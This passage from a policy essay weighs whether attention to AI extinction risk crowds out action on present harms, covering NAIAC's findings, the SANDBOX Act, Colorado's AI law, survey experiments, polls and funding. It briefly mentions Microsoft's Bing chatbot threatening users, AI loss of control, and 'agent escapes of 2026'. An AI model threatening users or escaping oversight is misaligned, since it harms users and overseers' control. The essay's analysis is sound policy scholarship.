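Industry had 12 of the 23 seats, counting the trade association, while organised labour had one. This supports Haven's complaint about industry, at least for this committee. However, a person's employer is only a rough guide to their views, and four of the 11 company members had jobs in ethics, privacy or trust. The count gives much less support to the idea that effective altruists had captured federal advice on AI. None of the four nonprofits works mainly on existential risk, and Clark was the member with the clearest link to the AI safety community.

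The committee did hear from people worried about extinction. Bengio (2023) wrote *NAIAC written statement* for a meeting of its AI Futures working group on 3 August 2023. He began with the risks of bias and discrimination, which he called better researched and established, then turned to misuse within one to three years and loss of control in perhaps as few as five, "with great uncertainty". Bengio asked for adaptive regulation, large investments in safety research, and classified work on defences against rogue AI. He thought the most urgent step was to start talks with China on shared principles.

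Larsen (2023), writing for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group focused on catastrophic risk, sent the committee stricter proposals in October. Companies would need a licence before developing or deploying a frontier model, and a regulator could pause a project in a clear national security emergency. Larsen also proposed registering advanced chips and using export controls to stop uncooperative countries from building advanced AI, but did not mention discrimination.

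NAIAC's *Findings* (2023), published that month, covers future risks, including catastrophic ones and the possibility of superintelligent AI acting against human values. It notes that experts disagree about whether any of the risks are existential. The experts' suggestions include several of Bengio's proposals, such as classified research and cooperation beyond the usual American allies. The committee also mentions licences for certain systems, but not a chip registry. Its treatment of the evidence is thin. For the concern that advanced AI could act unpredictably, it cites a Forbes Advisor list of AI statistics and trends.

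The committee also issued a two-sentence statement on existential risk. NAIAC's *Statement* (2023) holds that such arguments "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI". The other sentence adds that they should not crowd out opportunities to benefit society either, a point that an AI company could welcome and that people quote less readily in support of civil rights. The statement does not deny that existential risk is real or claim that anyone has neglected existing risks. It names no authors, so it can't be treated as Haven's own wording, though its opening sentence is close to the position she took before the Senate in December.

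Haven is one of six named contributors to the May 2024 findings, which came out of the working group on rights, trust and safety. Of the other five, four worked at Salesforce, Microsoft, IBM and Vera, and one was a Stanford law professor. The full committee then approved the text.

NAIAC defined AI safety to include simple systems as well as frontier models, and known harms such as discrimination as well as possible chemical, biological and nuclear catastrophes. It warned that too much attention to any one kind of risk would give an incomplete view. The committee cited the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to explain why technical tests are not enough. All three were caused partly by how organisations behaved and partly by the technology. Applying the sociotechnical approach to disasters in this way gives people worried about catastrophe a reason to want Haven's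 kind of research.

The committee also reported that 86% of existing evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do, rather than how people interact with it or how it affects society. It recommended that the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had launched six months earlier, cover the whole range of risks, and that the government fund more research on all of them.

The committee called the evidence for catastrophic risk "for now, largely speculative", citing statements by Venkatasubramanian and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Both had spoken at its hearing in March 2024, along with Raji, a Data & Society researcher, and staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 15 speakers did not include Bengio or anyone from the Center for AI Policy. Someone who believed the evidence was stronger would have reason to complain about who took part, as Haven had about industry.

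The definition is a reasonable compromise, but it is also the broad political banner that Chen had told advocates to resist six months before Haven helped write it. Although most of the named contributors were company staff, the definition gave Haven's concerns about bias and discrimination equal standing with catastrophe. But NAIAC only advises, and a company can accept a broad definition of safety more easily than a law that lets people sue it.

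### From federal advice to local power

Haven's later work is more directly about who holds power over AI. In October 2024, Haven and Ami Fields-Meyer published "AI’s Alarming Trend Toward Illiberalism" in Foreign Policy. The next year, Haven criticized a bill from Senator Ted Cruz in "Ted Cruz’s AI Sandbox Enables Dangerous Self-Regulation, Not Innovation". Haven had also objected to the pause letter over self-regulation, though Cruz's proposal was very different from a pause.

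Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. Hendrix and Lennett (2025) explain in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* that it would let AI developers apply to have federal regulations waived or modified while they test products or offer them temporarily. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had released the Blueprint, would run the scheme. Cruz said the bill would give developers "room to create" while still reducing risks to health and consumers (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*). The US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the bill.

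The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the White House office could override the heads of the agencies whose rules were at stake, and said the proposal "treats Americans as test subjects", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). The bill did not include the ban on state AI laws that the industry wanted. The Senate had rejected such a ban 99 to 1 that July.

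By then the politics of 2023 had changed a good deal. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, thought Cruz might be the most influential senator on AI, and placed the bill within a broader movement to remove constraints on the technology. Enforceable rights and licences for frontier models both conflict with that movement's aim. The dispute over Open Philanthropy continued. In 2025 or later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* discussed Horizon's funding again, this time in connection with the debate over exporting chips to China.

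With little prospect of the federal law Haven had asked for, Data & Society began to look for other ways to influence AI policy. In February 2026 it announced a programme called AI Civics. *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) has no byline, but Data & Society lists it among Haven's work. The programme is a response to "AI literacy", the training in AI tools that employers, schools and a Trump executive order have promoted. Data & Society argues that such training makes individuals responsible for keeping their jobs and teaches them nothing about influencing the decisions that put those jobs at risk. One of its researchers, Anuli Akanegbu, found in Atlanta that government and industry had never clearly defined the skills workers were supposed to acquire.

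AI Civics would teach people to use powers they already have. Workers can bargain collectively over AI in the workplace, residents can contest permits for data centres, and parents can press a school district to change what it buys. Data & Society is looking for partners through 2029, such as library systems and student groups, to write teaching materials that other communities can reuse for free. It developed the idea partly from audience feedback at a series of events with the New York Public Library in late 2025, where people who used AI every day were still uneasy about it and wanted ways to act. The feedback is evidence of some demand, but these audiences were probably more engaged than most people, so it can't be used to estimate how much demand there is.

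The programme is the most practical answer Haven's institute has given to the question of what society should automate, because a school board that votes against buying an AI tutor is making that decision. These powers affect frontier AI only indirectly, since residents who block a data centre may delay a company or send it to another county but get no say in what it trains.

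## Does concern about extinction crowd out action on present harms?

Haven's warning that doomsday scenarios could distract Congress depends on the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to documented harms, or action on them. Talk of extinction might make the public worry less about bias and lost jobs. It might use up lawmakers' limited time, or draw away money and staff. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own test.

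### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public directly. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

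Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

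The table gives the main effects of the existential headlines. The last column is the p-value, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. It is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
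| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, and in February they also made it seem more capable of immediate harm. Only the drop of 0.42 points in May favours the crowding-out claim, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so an effect as large as May's is unlikely. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

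The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made the more cautious claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they hardly test Haven's warning, which was about Congress. Five headlines in one sitting are much less exposure than years of news coverage. More importantly, a survey participant can give every danger a high score, while a Senate committee that spends a morning on one subject can't spend the same morning on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open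 what happens to regulators' attention and to funding.

Campaigners on existential risk may have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think messages centred on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long.

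### What voters wanted in 2023 and 2026

Haven told the Senate forum in December 2023 that action on "real, material harms is what the American people want", and cited polls that Pew and Axios had published the month before. According to Haven, most Americans were concerned about the use of AI in hiring, management and health care, and about its threat to their privacy and freedoms. But someone who worries about hiring software may worry about extinction too, so majority concern about one danger doesn't establish which law voters want first.

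By the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted action on both extinction risk and present harms. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports from an AP-NORC poll that eight in 10 adults think the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report from the same poll that the two goals drew about equal support. Only about half of adults thought it highly important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

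Haven was right that the public wants protection for workers. But she also urged lawmakers to respond to "the urgent concerns of their constituents rather than to unverifiable risks", and that contrast no longer holds, because loss of control is now one of those concerns. The polls are limited evidence, though, since "human control" could mean a person checking a benefits decision as easily as a defence against rogue machines, and "somewhat concerned" expresses only mild concern.

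### Lawmakers' time

The forum where Haven spoke was one of nine that senators held in the autumn of 2023, according to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. Others covered innovation and the workforce, and Schumer devoted the eighth to long-term risks. One forum in nine is far from dominating the agenda, but forums are easy to hold, so what became law is a better test.

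| Law or bill | Main target | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Discrimination in jobs, housing, loans and other areas | Replaced by a weaker law in May 2026, before it took effect |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination in employment | In effect since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 |
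| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate) | Frontier models | Introduced in autumn 2025, still a bill in August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Frontier models | Introduced in 2026, still under revision that November |

The dates for Illinois and New York come from AI Law Tracker's *Know Your AI Compliance Status*. The details of Colorado's case suggest that the broadest state anti-discrimination law did not survive for reasons other than crowding out, even though both frontier laws survived.

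Colorado's original Act came close to what Haven had asked Congress for. It covered any business that used high-risk AI for important decisions about people, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). These businesses had to run a risk management programme, carry out yearly impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Fear of extinction did not stop legislators from passing the Act in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement.

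Industry opposed the Act from the start, and Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. The Act's start date was delayed from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that parts of the Act violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that Polis had also backed a Republican proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

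Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May. It passed its final Senate vote by 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. From January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system helps to decide something important about them, and explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them. People can correct wrong data and ask for human review. According to EPIC, the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It gives individuals no new right to sue, but the ACLU of Colorado still testified in favour of it, according to a hearing record from the Colorado General Assembly (2026), perhaps because it was the best law still available.

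Business groups then tried to influence the replacement. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published.

None of these accounts mentions anyone who argued that Colorado should worry about extinction instead. The opponents were companies, a governor who wanted lighter rules and a federal administration hostile to state regulation. Opposition to regulation explains this failure much better than concern about extinction does.

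It also helps to explain why the frontier laws survived. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, describes SB 53 as requiring transparency, safety disclosures and incident reports, and protecting whistleblowers. Its duties fall on the few companies that build frontier models, while Colorado's original Act reached employers, lenders, landlords and insurers, who together have far more lobbyists. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California frontier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Demanding laws on both frontier models and discrimination ran into trouble, but Illinois passed a narrower discrimination law.

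The federal record is harder to interpret because Congress has passed so little. Members of Congress had been introducing versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act without success since 2019, well before the open letters, though perhaps senators would have acted on bias in 2024 if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### The price of a frontier law

Members of Congress could agree to preempt state protections, overriding them with federal law, in exchange for federal rules on frontier models. This form of crowding out deserves more worry than the one Haven describes.

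In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected. A safety group also objected, saying the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft that September made a similar exchange, combining a duty of care for AI companies and a power to stop dangerous releases with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

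The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from their June draft, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It would not affect generally applicable laws or rules for businesses that use AI. As written, it threatens laws like SB 53 more than laws like Colorado's. In November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum that would let stronger state laws stand.

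The Trump administration has targeted anti-discrimination rules more directly. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal singled out. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law, and Congress has not passed a statute that does so.

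Not all supporters of a frontier law want this bargain. Knapp, of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, complains that the fight over preemption could keep federal safety bills from passing. Opponents of strict rules also tend to lump the two concerns together. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, the Center for Data Innovation warns of an alliance between progressive Democrats and populist Republicans that might seek pauses in AI development along with rules on children's access and competition. This is an opponent's description of a possible coalition, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if concern about extinction crowded out action on present harms.

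### Money and staff

Nobody seems to have published totals good enough to show whether money for existential risk came out of budgets for present harms, but individual grants show a large imbalance. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to DAIR. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $97 million.

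An imbalance in funding doesn't show that one cause took money from the other, though. In 2021 Ford gave the League $570,000 over five years. Its 2023 grant, made after both open letters, was worth nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures cover only a few funders and the first months after the letters, so they don't rule out a slower shift. But Open Philanthropy's donors would probably have funded other effective altruist causes instead, not the League.

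Staffing is a stronger case for Haven's side. A Horizon fellow costs a Senate office little and need not displace other staff, but may still change what the office works on. As far as the published evidence shows, offices had no equally large supply of outside-funded civil rights specialists.

### Shared causes

Members of the AI safety community usually answer the crowding-out claim in general, without naming Haven. Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME essay, that present and future harms have the same causes. Both had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it.

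One cause of present harms is that developers can't make AI systems reliably behave as intended. The essay's example is the healthcare algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs. Another cause is competition without much accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to push companies into giving more capable systems too much power.

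They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and research on social effects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from present systems could make other existential risks worse.

Haven could accept nearly all of this and use it to argue that, if the causes are the same, Congress should start with the visible injuries, where it can check whether a remedy works. She could also dispute the diagnosis of the Dutch case. The tax authority chose to demand large repayments from families based on a risk profile, and more reliable software would not have made that fair.

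Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the overlap has limits. Monitoring large computing clusters does not help a person whose home-care hours were cut by software. Malo Bourgon told the Senate forum that general AI systems are different and that lawmakers could not reuse the approach of the last fifty years (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023)). If Bourgon is right, starting with present harms would also leave some of the most important work undone.

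### The false binary

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren’t binary* that people concerned about AI don't divide neatly into two hostile camps. In the caricature, the "Ethics" camp cares about social harms and thinks AI is overhyped, while the "Alignment" camp cares about extinction and treats preventing it as a technical problem. In practice, people's views overlap, members of each camp disagree with one another, and some people belong to neither. Members of both camps tend to distrust technology companies, want impact assessments and support many of the same policies.

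Haven accepts that doomsday is a risk, so she does not fit the caricature herself. But her best answer is that the choice she described doesn't depend on there being two camps. A senator who cares about both extinction and present harms still has to decide which bill to push. Bristow and colleagues also give her some support, by accepting that talk of existential risk has value for companies and by identifying real differences under the stereotypes. Better manners between the camps would not remove these differences. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build machines beyond human control, while Ethics researchers think this is negligible or impossible in the foreseeable future. Alignment researchers also tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, whereas Ethics researchers give extra weight to people who already carry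 the heaviest burdens.

### Precaution

The remaining reply is that a severe enough danger deserves attention before anyone has proved it, because the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be for people to take it seriously. *Big bang, low bar* makes this argument in response to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday.

In the simplest analysis, a law is worth having if *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *d* is how far the law reduces the probability of disaster, *L* is the loss if disaster happens, and *C* is what is given up for the law, including other work that lawmakers put off. With eight billion people alive, a law that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Many researchers think the chance of extinction is far higher than one in a million. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median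 machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to outcomes such as extinction at 5%.

Haven's best answer concerns *d*, the reduction in the probability of disaster. She told the Senate that doomsday scenarios are not "tractable safety engineering problems", and if nobody knows what would prevent the disaster, a law against it may not reduce its probability at all. A one-in-a-million reduction is impossible to tell from zero, so the same calculation could justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined catastrophe. The benefit of restoring a disabled person's home-care hours is much easier to establish.

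This answer is strong against burdensome measures with uncertain effects, but weak against measures that are easy to adopt. Testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents require little of lawmakers, and Haven wanted mandatory testing and reporting anyway. The agent escapes of 2026 also gave regulators specific failures to prevent, so *d* is less uncertain than it was. The harder cases are licences, moratoriums and international agreements, where *C* is large and a mistake in either direction would have serious consequences.
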